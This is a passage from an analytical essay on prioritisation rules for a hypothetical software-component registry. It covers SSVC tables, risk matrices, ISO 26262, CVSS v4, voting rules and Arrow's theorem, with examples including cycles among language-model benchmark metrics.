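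SSVC's developers use monotonicity to fill in rows as well as to check them. CERT/CC's *Decision Points are Ordered Sets* explains that the outcome for a profile must lie between the outcomes for the profiles just above and below it, or match one of them. For example, if the registry restricts (2,1,0) and holds (2,3,0), it must restrict or hold (2,2,0). For this to work, the levels and outcomes must be ordered, but the distances between them don't need to be fixed. Some rows are still left open, and somebody has to make a judgement about those.

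That judgement depends on the organisation's *risk appetite*, which is how much risk it is willing to accept. In one row of CISA's table, attackers are already exploiting a flaw to gain total control, but they can't exploit it automatically, and its impact on mission and well-being is low. CISA chose Track for this row. A more cautious organisation could choose Attend instead and leave the other 35 rows unchanged, and its table would still be monotonic.

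CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends that organisations change the outcomes freely but keep the definitions of the dimensions, so that two teams can see exactly where their policies differ. It also suggests writing out one numbered line for each combination, so that people can easily start a discussion by saying "I'm unsure about row 16".

A policy change can affect more rows in the registry's table. If the registry becomes more cautious and refuses (0,3,0), monotonicity requires it to also refuse seven other profiles that it currently holds, such as (1,3,0). The check will list all seven.

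Writing the outcomes row by row makes value judgements easier to find. Critics can object to a particular row, whereas with a weighted score they would first have to work out which weights produced the outcome. But a table doesn't show that its value judgements, such as CISA's choice of Track, are right, any more than a weighted score shows that its weights are right.

### How much detail is worth having

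An early SSVC table for organisations that install patches had 225 rows and only four outcomes, an average of about 56 rows per outcome. (CERT/CC gives 65, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.) Analysts were spending time on fine distinctions that didn't affect the decision, and CERT/CC adds that a more complex process leaves more room for mistakes.

CERT/CC sets no firm limit on size, but it suggests asking whether analysts use all the information once every outcome covers more than 15 rows. With four outcomes, that is about 60 rows. CERT/CC's own version 2 table for the same organisations still had 108.

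To find out which dimensions matter least, CERT/CC randomly shuffles one dimension's levels among the rows and counts how many outcomes change. In the registry's table, shuffling the levels of access changes 12.5% of the outcomes on average, compared with 25% for origin and 50% for behaviour. Access matters least because it affects the outcome only if the other two dimensions are both at 0 or 1. If shuffling a dimension never changes an outcome, the organisation can drop that dimension from the table.

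CERT/CC's *SSVC CSV Analyzer*, a small program for checking rule tables, can also measure the effect of leaving out a dimension. In its example, a later table for organisations that install patches, the importance scores are 0.35 for exploitation, 0.29 for harm to people, 0.18 for automation and 0.17 for exposure to attackers. None of these is close to zero, so no dimension is an obvious candidate for removal.

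A low figure doesn't always justify dropping a dimension. CERT/CC gives three reasons to keep one:

- it separates a few important cases that the table couldn't otherwise tell apart;
- its level is easy to find out, perhaps automatically;
- it helps to define other dimensions more clearly.

Rare but important distinctions are most worth keeping when safety is at stake. Suppose the registry adds a yes/no dimension for whether a component runs in medical devices, which doubles the table to 128 rows. The answer changes only one decision. The registry normally restricts a component with the profile (3,1,1), but holds it if it runs in medical devices. Shuffling the answers would change only about one outcome in 128, but the registry should keep asking the question if that one decision might keep a faulty component out of insulin pumps.

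The shuffling test counts all rows equally, although some profiles occur far more often than others and some mistakes do far more damage. If nearly all components have clean tests and well-known authors, access will determine the outcome in most real cases despite its low score. The registry could improve the test by weighting each row by how often it occurs and how much damage a wrong outcome would do.

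### Do analysts choose the same row?

Two analysts who use the same table can still reach different decisions if they assign different levels. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports a pilot test of this problem for version 1. Six people assessed nine flaws, three each in safety-critical systems, regulated systems and general computing. They assessed each flaw twice, once as the supplier, which writes the patch, and once as the *deployer*, which installs it.

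Everyone received the same information about each flaw. They first worked alone, then met to discuss their disagreements, and could change their answers afterward. CERT/CC measured agreement after the meeting using *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

| What the analysts judged | Kappa | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 | 1 step of a possible 2 |
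| Technical impact | 0.679 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure to attackers | 0.480 | 1 of 2 |
| Value to the supplier's portfolio | 0.257 | 1 of 1 |
| Impact on the mission | 0.146 | 2 of 4 |
| Impact on safety | 0.122 | 2 of 4 |
| Resulting priority for the deployer | 0.295 | 2 of 3 |
| Resulting priority for the supplier | 0.226 | 1 of 3 |

CERT/CC calls the results encouraging but not conclusive. That seems generous to me, because agreement on the final priorities was low even after discussion. For at least one flaw, two deployers' priorities were two steps apart, the same gap as between waiting for regular maintenance and acting immediately.

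Kappa tends to be lower when there are more options, so the results for safety and mission, with five levels each, aren't directly comparable with those for two-level dimensions. Kappa also counts a small disagreement as heavily as a large one. On the other hand, five of the six participants had helped write SSVC and probably shared assumptions that other analysts wouldn't, which may have raised their agreement.

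The pilot led to about ten changes. The developers dropped portfolio value because they saw no clear way to fix it, and replaced it with a measure of how useful the flaw would be to an attacker. They kept safety and mission but added advice on how to gather the information for them. They did not repeat the experiment to check whether agreement had improved.

The pilot also compared SSVC's priorities with CVSS scores. One flaw let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose. Its CVSS score was 5.3 ("medium"), but SSVC's recommendation was to deal with it ahead of regular maintenance, because a proof of concept existed and the effects on safety could be hazardous. A flaw in financial software scored 8.8 ("high"), but SSVC's recommendation was to wait for regular maintenance. The comparison doesn't show which order would prevent more harm, though many people would prefer SSVC's.

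Spring, Householder and colleagues describe their tables as hypotheses that need empirical testing before anyone can justifiably call them fit for use. CISA says SSVC has helped it to prioritise better, but offers no figures. A proper test would track the flaws given the lowest priority by a table and count how many lead to successful attacks.

More recent work tries to save analysts' time. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) describes SSVC assessments as labour-intensive and proposes using language models for them. In *Automating SSVC*, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compares its own exploitation levels with CISA's. The two matched for all the flaws that CISA rated as actively exploited and for 86.7% of those with only a proof of concept. However, the pilot's analysts already agreed most on exploitation, so testing automated assessments on safety and mission would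 be more informative.

### Sixteen rows for federal agencies

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, requires compliance with matching rules by 7 December 2026.

The table for the directive, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out, has only four yes/no dimensions. They cover whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total rather than partial control. The 16 outcomes fit in a small grid:

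| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

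"Investigation" means the agency also has to look for signs that attackers have already broken in. The table is monotonic and has no idle dimension.

No weighted score could reproduce these deadlines, because they violate preferential independence: which of two flaws is more urgent can depend on whether outsiders can reach the system. For example, attackers might be able to exploit an unlisted flaw automatically to gain total control, while a listed flaw can't be exploited automatically and gives them only partial control. If outsiders can't reach the system, the deadline is 14 days for the listed flaw and 60 for the unlisted one. On an exposed system, the unlisted flaw's deadline drops to 3 days, while the listed flaw's stays at 14.

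The directive's table is also much easier to apply than CISA's 36-row table from 2022, partly because it no longer includes mission or public well-being. Those factors resemble the two on which the pilot's analysts agreed least. Dropping them probably makes decisions more consistent, but it also means treating vital and trivial systems alike.

### Keeping a table up to date

A small table is also easier to maintain. If the registry adds a dimension, it has to review every row again, even those whose outcomes it expects to keep. CERT/CC advises treating a dimension as new, and renaming it, whenever a level is added or removed, because old and new assessments may no longer mean the same thing.

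It also recommends giving every table a name and a version number. The registry should record the version with each decision, along with the levels the reviewers assigned. If a component the registry approved two years ago turns out to be harmful, its staff can then find out whether the reviewers chose the wrong level, the table had the wrong outcome for that row, or the registry has since changed its policy.

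## Can a rule table lose distinctions too?

The registry's table puts the component (3,3,0) on hold. This component has very broad access and a developer nobody can vouch for. Suppose the developer then proves who they are. If the registry's staff lift the hold and approve the component, it gets unrestricted access to users' systems, even though the registry restricts (3,0,0).

This happens because the reviewers stop at the first rule that applies. The outcome "hold until verified" records the problem with the origin but not the one with access. The profile (0,3,0) gets the same outcome, but it needs no restriction once the origin is clear. Of the 16 profiles that the table puts on hold, the 8 with level 2 or 3 on access all have this problem.

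One remedy is to reassess the component after the hold, which works as long as somebody remembers to do it. The reviewers enter the new level for origin, read the table again and arrive at "approve with restricted access". The other remedy is to return every condition that applies, so that (3,3,0) gets "hold, then restrict". This would also help developers. At present, the developer of a component rated (3,3,3) hears only about the bad behaviour, and learns about the other two problems one at a time after fixing it.

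### Risk matrices

The *risk matrix* is a far more widespread rule table. Its rows show how likely a hazard is and its columns show how severe it would be. The colour of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows the hazard's priority. Governments use risk matrices for national risk registers, and armed forces and construction companies use them too.

The registry's reviewers start with levels, but users of a risk matrix often start with quantities and sort them into categories. They can therefore lose a distinction either when they choose the category or when several cells share a colour. Krisper repeats an example of the first kind, based on a US military standard. A one-ounce fuel spill five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, while a ten-pound spill once a week adds up to 10 pounds. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the matrix ranks them only by the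 size of a single spill and gives the smaller weekly total the higher priority.

The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He compares a matrix's colours with a quantitative measure of risk, the probability of a hazard multiplied by its severity. His minimum requirement, *weak consistency*, is that every hazard in a red cell should have a higher quantitative risk than every hazard in a green one, so a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell.

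To see why, suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and a red cell lies directly above a green one. Both cells cover severities from 0.4 to 0.6, and they meet at a probability of 0.4. A hazard with probability 0.39 and severity 0.59 is green, and its risk is 0.23. A hazard with probability 0.41 and severity 0.41 is red, but its risk is 0.17. This happens wherever red meets green, because the risk is always higher at one end of the shared edge than at the other, so a green hazard near the high end is worse than a red one near the low end.

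Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains two further conditions. A small increase in both probability and severity should not take a hazard straight from green to red (*betweenness*), and cells that cover the same quantitative risks should have the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned (*consistent colouring*). With three colours and three categories on each scale, only one matrix satisfies all of these conditions:

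| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

If the three categories are equally wide, this matrix rates a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome as green. Few approval bodies would accept that. They can avoid it by reserving the bottom row for very small probabilities, but the conditions don't require this.

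Many organisations don't meet the conditions. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, most of the oil-industry papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells standing for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

### How much a matrix can compare

Cox says that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The exact figure depends on the matrix and the hazards. If probability and severity are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, about 12% of pairs in the matrix above consist of a red hazard and a green one, so the red one is certainly the greater risk. In another 43%, both hazards have the same colour. In the remaining 44%, exactly one hazard is yellow, and the colours might be in the wrong order. With four categories on each scale and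 the colouring that Cox's conditions require, the share of pairs whose order is certain rises to 22%.

These figures matter less to the registry than to someone ranking hazards, because the registry never has to decide which of two components is worse. It does have to watch for what Cox calls *range compression*, where very different risks get the same rating. If those risks require different actions, the rating fails the test for a lost distinction.

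Range compression can be severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for twelve infections that donated blood can transmit. They took the frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors and gave each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000. Among the infections rated "low", frequency multiplied by severity ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of about 1,000.

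### Worse than tossing a coin

A matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Cox shows this for a matrix that classes probability and severity as either low or high. It rates a hazard green if both are low, red if both are high, and yellow otherwise.

For example, suppose a company counts a probability as high from 50% and a loss as high from £500,000. All its hazards happen to lie on a line where the probability is 0.75 minus the loss in millions of pounds. Three of them are:

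| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 65% | £100,000 | £65,000 | Yellow |
| In between | 35% | £400,000 | £140,000 | Green |
| Rare and severe | 15% | £600,000 | £90,000 | Yellow |

The company would deal with the two yellow hazards first, although the green one has the largest expected loss. Every green hazard on this line has an expected loss above £125,000 and every yellow one has an expected loss below it, so the matrix misorders every pair of hazards with different colours. Ordering them at random would get half of these pairs right on average. Weak consistency doesn't prevent this, because it only concerns red and green hazards.

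Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because people have usually already acted to make the most serious hazards rare. In their blood data, frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Yet among the twelve real infections, every one rated "medium" had a higher calculated risk than every one rated "low". The researchers found reversals only after adding four hypothetical hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. One of these, rated "medium", had a risk of 0.5, while a real virus rated "low" had a risk of 10 on the same curve. The problem can therefore arise with realistic numbers, but the study gives little idea of how often it does.

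### In defence of matrices

A reversal is only a mistake if the organisation wants to rank hazards by expected loss. If a £600,000 loss would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to deal with that hazard first, even if the hazard's expected loss is smaller. But this reason doesn't apply to the common and mild hazard, which has both a smaller loss and a smaller expected loss than the green one.

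Vatanpour and colleagues want to keep matrices. They think building one can start a useful discussion among staff about what might go wrong, as long as the result informs the decision and doesn't replace it. They also say they have no viable alternative for hazards whose frequency and severity are unknown. Krisper would rather replace matrices with ranges of numerical estimates and simulations. That would keep more of the information, but where data are scarce, the estimates might be little better than guesses.

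Cox himself recommends caution, not abolition. He thinks that people should use matrices only with a careful explanation of the judgements built into them.

The labels on a matrix affect whether people understand those judgements. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category is five times as likely as the one before, but the 2017 version numbered them 1 to 5. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants found it easier to compare risks when the labels increased in proportion to the quantities, as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 do. Matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text. Better labels don't change which hazards share a cell, but they make it harder to forget how wide a range of risk a cell can cover.

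### Warnings that fall as the danger rises

Weather services use risk matrices to decide which warnings to issue. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, show how the choice of categories can hide a danger. They work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, and one of their examples is a warning service for heavy rain, in which a severity category counts only if its probability is at least 10%. They compare two forecasts:

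| Forecast | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | None |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | Yellow |

Forecast A is clearly more threatening, but it triggers no warning because its danger is spread over three categories, each just below the threshold.

Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecast A then has probabilities of 27%, 18% and 9%, and the first two are high enough for at least a yellow warning. The forecaster selects one cell in each column, and the service issues the highest warning level among them. This worst-of rule works here because all the cells already contain warning levels on the same scale.

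The registry could make a similar mistake if it replaced its single dimension for access with separate ones for files, network and camera. A component could then stay just below the limit on each while having alarming access overall.

Taggart and Wilke also explain how to choose the probability thresholds. If missing an event is m times as bad as a false alarm, the service should warn when the probability is at least 1/(1 + m). In their example of a town on a river, failing to warn of a breached levee is about four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%. (The registry's break-even point of 1 in 11 comes from the same formula, with m = 10.)

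Their method also provides a way to check the forecasts afterwards. At a threshold of 20%, a forecaster gets a penalty of 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. Forecasters can expect the lowest total penalty if they fill in the matrix according to what they really believe. Taggart and Wilke tried this on rainfall from a tropical cyclone in Queensland, using 177 rain gauges. They present it as an illustration, and one storm couldn't show that the new matrix leads to better warnings.

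They based much of their work on the UK Met Office's matrix, which seems to use separate severity categories. They acknowledge that the Met Office's practice may be closer to their proposal than its published matrices suggest.

### The car industry's Action Priority table

In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations replaced the risk priority number with a table called *Action Priority*. It uses the same three ratings but gives each combination a high, medium or low priority, so Barsalou's two failures with a product of 120 get different priorities.

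This table can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one, although people often say it puts severity first. It gives a low priority to a failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2, and a high priority to one with severity 7, occurrence 8 and detection 1. This seems sensible, since the first failure is very rare and the engineers would probably catch it. A lexicographic order starting with severity would have ranked the first failure higher.

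The table also loses distinctions. It treats severities 9 and 10 alike in every row, although 10 means a failure endangers people and 9 means it breaks a regulation. An engineer with time to fix only one of two such failures would have to look at the original ratings.

### A sum printed as a table

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 also has a table, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop a part of a car. It combines three class numbers:

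- severity, from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from 1 to 4, for how often drivers are in a situation where the hazard could cause harm;
- controllability, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers could hardly prevent the harm.

The outcome is one of four integrity levels, from A to D, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The standard prints all 36 combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the correct outcome for every one of them:

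| Sum of the class numbers | Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | QM | 18 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 10 | D | 1 |

So this table is a score with equal weights, and it allows as much compensation as any other sum. For example, a potentially fatal hazard that drivers can't control but very rarely meet (3 + 1 + 3) gets level A, and so does a hazard that causes light injuries in everyday driving and that most drivers can control (1 + 4 + 2).

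There is a reasonable argument for adding the class numbers. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic, so each class stands for a multiple of the one before. If that multiple is about the same on all three scales, adding the class numbers has roughly the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities, which would give something like an expected harm. But nobody has shown that a fatal injury is worse than a severe one by the same factor that separates two exposure classes.

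Because each class adds one point, a doubtful classification can easily change the outcome. If severity and controllability are both 3, for example, moving from exposure class 2 to 3 raises the level from B to C, and the line between those two classes is unclear. Krisper says that moving from D to C can halve the development effort, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to argue for the lower class.

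The sum doesn't work if one of the classes is 0. The standard uses 0 for hazards that injure nobody, situations that practically never occur, and hazards that drivers can generally control. A 0 in any class means that the hazard needs no integrity level, whatever the other classes are. For example, 3 + 4 + 0 is 7, which would otherwise give level A, but this hazard needs no level. The standard therefore combines a sum with three gates, each of which makes the outcome more lenient.

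### CVSS version 4

CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, moved from a formula to a table with version 4. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, built the table. The inputs have about 15 million possible combinations, far too many for experts to compare, so FIRST divided them into 270 sets and asked experts to compare representatives of these sets. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their game results. A set gained points when an expert judged it more severe than another.

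Five members of the group responsible for CVSS marked where they would separate low, medium, high and critical, and FIRST used the average. A computer then grouped sets with similar points until they fitted the available scores from 0.0 to 10.0. Small adjustments within each set mean that changing a single input usually changes the score by at least 0.1.

FIRST chose the sets before it asked the experts, so the experts could only judge differences between sets. FIRST's specification, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, lists five groups of inputs that determine the set: how the attacker gets in (3 levels), how difficult the attack is (2), the damage to the vulnerable system and how much that damage matters to its owner (5), the damage to other systems (3), and whether attackers already exploit the flaw (3). These levels give 270 combinations.

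Like the old formula, version 4 gives the same score to a complete leak of data, complete tampering and a complete shutdown if all the other inputs are the same and there is no other damage. The three attacks belong to the same set, and the adjustments don't separate them because each is three steps below the most severe combination in that set. Users can separate them by stating, for instance, that confidentiality matters more to them than availability. But FIRST leaves this to the users. Suppliers and public databases typically publish only the basic score.

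Version 4 restores another distinction in its inputs but loses it again in the score. Version 3 gave the same "high" complexity grade to attacks that must get around security defences and attacks that depend on lucky timing. FIRST considered the first kind much harder and complained that both lowered the score by the same amount, so version 4 records the two difficulties separately. But it puts a flaw with only the first difficulty in the same set as an otherwise identical flaw with only the second. Both are at the top of that set on this group of inputs, so they get the same score.

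A rule table can also lose information about danger to people. An analyst has two ways to record that exploiting a flaw might injure someone. One is as supplementary information, which never changes the score. The other is as an adjustment for a particular user's environment, which can put the flaw in a more severe set. The basic score cannot include this danger, so a hospital that reads only the published score for an infusion pump could miss a finding that the supplier has correctly recorded.

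CERT/CC also removed the number. In its *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, a series of small tables leads directly to a severity rating such as "high". CERT/CC says that this rating matches the official calculator's, and that this shows people can set priorities without numerical scores. Without the number, people can't read too much into the difference between 8.8 and 8.9, but the distinction between a leak and a shutdown is still lost because CERT/CC uses the same sets as FIRST.

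### Checking which profiles share an outcome

An approval body can check a formula for lost distinctions in the same way as a table. It lists all the profiles that lead to each outcome, picks the ones that differ most, and asks whether they require the same action, both now and at the next step. In the registry's table, this would soon turn up (0,3,0) and (3,3,0) among the held components. With 15 million combinations, nobody can read the whole list, but the definitions of the sets fit on a page or two, and comparing a few very different members of each set doesn't take long.

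The registry's own table can also be written as a score. Levels 0 and 1 add no points. Level 2 or 3 adds 1 point on access, 2 on origin and 4 on behaviour. The registry refuses a component with 4 or more points, holds one with 2 or 3 and restricts one with 1, which gives the same outcome as the table for all 64 profiles. The total contains more information than the table's outcome. The profiles (0,3,0) and (3,3,0) are both held, but the first has 2 points and the second has 3, so an official who sees the total knows that the second component still needs restricted access after the hold.

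## Should dimensions or assessors be allowed to vote?

Weighted scores, gates and rule tables require someone to judge how much one risk matters compared with another. Voting seems to avoid that judgement because every dimension gets one vote and the majority wins.

Suppose the registry retests components it approved years ago, and three of them now look suspicious. Its staff have to decide which to investigate first.

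| Component | Access | Origin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A *pairwise majority* vote compares two components at a time and ranks the one that is worse on more dimensions as more urgent. P is worse than Q on access and origin, so P comes before Q. Q is worse than R on access and behaviour, so Q comes before R. But R is worse than P on origin and behaviour, so R comes before P. Whichever component the staff pick as most urgent, another is worse on two of the three dimensions. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in the eighteenth century.

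### The Borda count

The *Borda count* avoids cycles by adding up ranks. With n components, the worst one on a dimension gets n points, the next worst gets n − 1, and so on. The component with the most points goes first. P, Q and R each get 6 points, so they tie.

Engineers often compare designs two at a time in a chart and count how many comparisons each one wins. *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (Dym, Wood and Scott, 2002) shows that these charts give the same results as the Borda count.

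The trouble with the Borda count is that adding candidates can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the staff are comparing only two components, (3,3,0) and (2,2,3). (3,3,0) is worse on access and origin, so it goes first by 5 points to 4. Then (1,1,2) and (0,0,1) join the queue. Now (3,3,0) has 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points and (2,2,3) has 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so (2,2,3) goes first, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

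One could defend the change because both newcomers lie between the two original components on behaviour, which suggests that the gap there is large. However, the developer of (3,3,0) could upload the newcomers deliberately to delay an investigation. Dym and his co-authors call the theoretical consequences of such reversals devastating but doubt that the practical ones are as bad. Their doubt is easier to accept when engineers are comparing their own designs than when anyone can submit to a registry.

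### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. His theorem covers rules that receive only a ranking of the candidates on each dimension, possibly with ties, and return one overall ranking. If there are at least two dimensions and three candidates, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the registry | A rule that violates it |
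|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings | Pairwise majority, if the registry uses it only when there is no cycle |
| Social ordering | The result ranks all the components, without cycles | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | A component that is worse than another on every dimension also ranks as worse overall | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two components depends only on how each dimension orders those two | Borda count |
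| Non-dictatorship | No single dimension settles every comparison in which its levels differ | Lexicographic order |

The three dimensions split two to one on each pair among P, Q and R. A rule that treats all dimensions alike and all components alike, and looks at each pair separately, must therefore follow the majority on all three pairs, oppose it on all three, or declare three ties. Following or opposing the majority produces a cycle.

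Declaring ties fails for other components, such as (3,2,3), (2,3,1) and (1,1,2). The dimensions split two to one between the first and second, and again between the second and third, so both pairs would tie. The first and third would then have to tie as well, but the first is worse on every dimension. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat the dimensions differently. The only rules that meet the other four conditions make one dimension a dictator.

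### Cycles in language-model benchmarks

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined how often cycles and reversals happen with real data, using the results of 23 older language models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. They treated measurements such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters.

On formal logic questions, for example, a version of GPT-4 was more accurate than a Qwen1.5 model and gave shorter answers. The Qwen model was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers, so the three models form a cycle in which each beats the next on two of the three measures.

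Gordienko and her co-authors found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count makes cycles look more common than they are. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, and 22 models form 1,540 groups of three. When the researchers tested 83 chosen or random sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

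Many of those metric sets contained several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which naturally agree. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the share of consistent rankings fell to 80.8%. The registry is closer to this case, since its dimensions measure different things.

The researchers also tested the Borda count on accuracy, time and length. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models, added one more and ranked them again. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models swapped places. In world history, adding a Llama-2 model that was less accurate than the other 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

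### Single-peaked rankings

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every combination of rankings, but real rankings may follow a pattern that rules out cycles. One such pattern is *single-peakedness*, where the candidates can be arranged along a single line so that each voter has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes candidates less the further away they are. Voters' rankings of possible tax rates might fit this pattern.

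Gordienko and colleagues give an example with two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5, tested on questions about human ageing:

| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4, later version | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-4, later version |
| Output length | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, later version |

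Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked if the models are ordered with the earlier GPT-4 between the other two. The earlier GPT-4 outranks each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of single-peaked rankings cannot produce a majority cycle. If the voters are ordered from left to right by the position of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any candidate to its left, because the middle voter and everyone to their right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for candidates to its right. The rankings are still single-peaked after the winner is removed, so the step can be repeated until every candidate is ranked.

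The rankings of P, Q and R don't fit the pattern. With three candidates, the pattern requires that the one in the middle of the line is no voter's last choice. But each of P, Q and R comes last on one dimension, so none of them can be in the middle.

In the MMLU data, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings (41%), where a setting is one set of models combined with one set of metrics. Much of this comes from easy cases, since 35 of the 83 model sets contained only three models, and even random rankings of three models by three metrics are single-peaked 78% of the time. Rankings were single-peaked on all subjects in 99% of the settings that used only accuracy metrics, but in 33% of the rest. Another benchmark compared seven machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time, and none of its 80 datasets gave single-peaked rankings.

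An approval body should therefore check for this structure instead of assuming it. The registry could not rely on the structure even after a successful check, because an attacker can submit a component that breaks it.

### Does the theorem apply to approvals?

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives, so it doesn't apply to a choice between approving and refusing. It also doesn't restrict rules that use more than rankings, such as a weighted score on comparable scales.

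The registry's rule table is another example. It is stricter with (3,0,0) than with (0,1,0), but more lenient with (1,0,0) than with (0,3,0). In both pairs, one component is worse on access, the other is worse on origin, and their behaviour is equal. A rule that used only rankings and ignored all other components would have to put both pairs in the same order, but the table can treat them differently because it uses the levels.

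The theorem matters for combining evidence or criteria only when such extra information is unavailable. In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, Stegenga (2011) argues that this is often the case. He treats kinds of evidence as voters and hypotheses as candidates. For instance, animal experiments, mathematical models and patterns of past outbreaks might each rank three hypotheses about how influenza spreads. Stegenga accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if scientists can measure how strongly each kind of evidence supports each hypothesis. But he thinks scientists can often justify only rankings, because there are several rational but conflicting ways to weigh a study's quality and relevance.

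Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that scientists nearly always know something about how relevant and reliable their sources are. Even choosing which sources to include means giving some of them a weight above zero and the others none. He gives an example in which three sources score three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total |
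|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

The rankings form a cycle, but y is clearly ahead if the sources are equally reliable, and z is ahead if source 3 deserves ten times the weight of the others. Lehtinen sees no reason to discard this information.

He also argues that the theorem matters in practice only if a cycle occurs. That is true of pairwise majority but not of the Borda count. The reversal between (3,3,0) and (2,2,3) happened without a cycle, since (3,3,0) beats each of the other three components by two dimensions to one.

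Philosophers have had a similar debate about how to choose between scientific theories. *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) describes Samir Okasha's suggestion to treat virtues such as simplicity and accuracy as voters that rank the theories. Lehtinen finds this case stronger than Stegenga's, because people may never agree on how much each virtue should count.

Scott and Antonsson (1999) conclude in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design, because combining criteria differs from combining different people's preferences. Their opponents reply that the two problems have the same mathematical structure. They do, but a design team can decide how much heavier a part can be for a given gain in strength, which gives it more information than the rankings the theorem assumes.

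The registry, too, has already compared risks across dimensions, because it decided that (3,0,0) requires a restriction and (0,0,3) a refusal. Arrow's theorem is a good reason not to replace those judgements with rankings, but it is no reason to think that a sound decision rule is impossible.

### When the majority outvotes the finding of harm

A vote can approve a dangerous component even when it produces no cycles. Suppose each dimension votes for the action that its level would require by itself. The outcomes are ordered, so if each dimension ranks an outcome lower the further it is from its own choice, preferences are single-peaked and the middle vote wins. For (0,0,3), the votes are approve, approve and refuse, so the registry would approve the component that steals passwords.

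A pass/fail vote has the same problem. If levels 0 and 1 count as a pass and two passes are enough, the registry would approve 32 of the 64 profiles, including 8 with level 2 or 3 on behaviour. Its rule table approves only 8 profiles in total.

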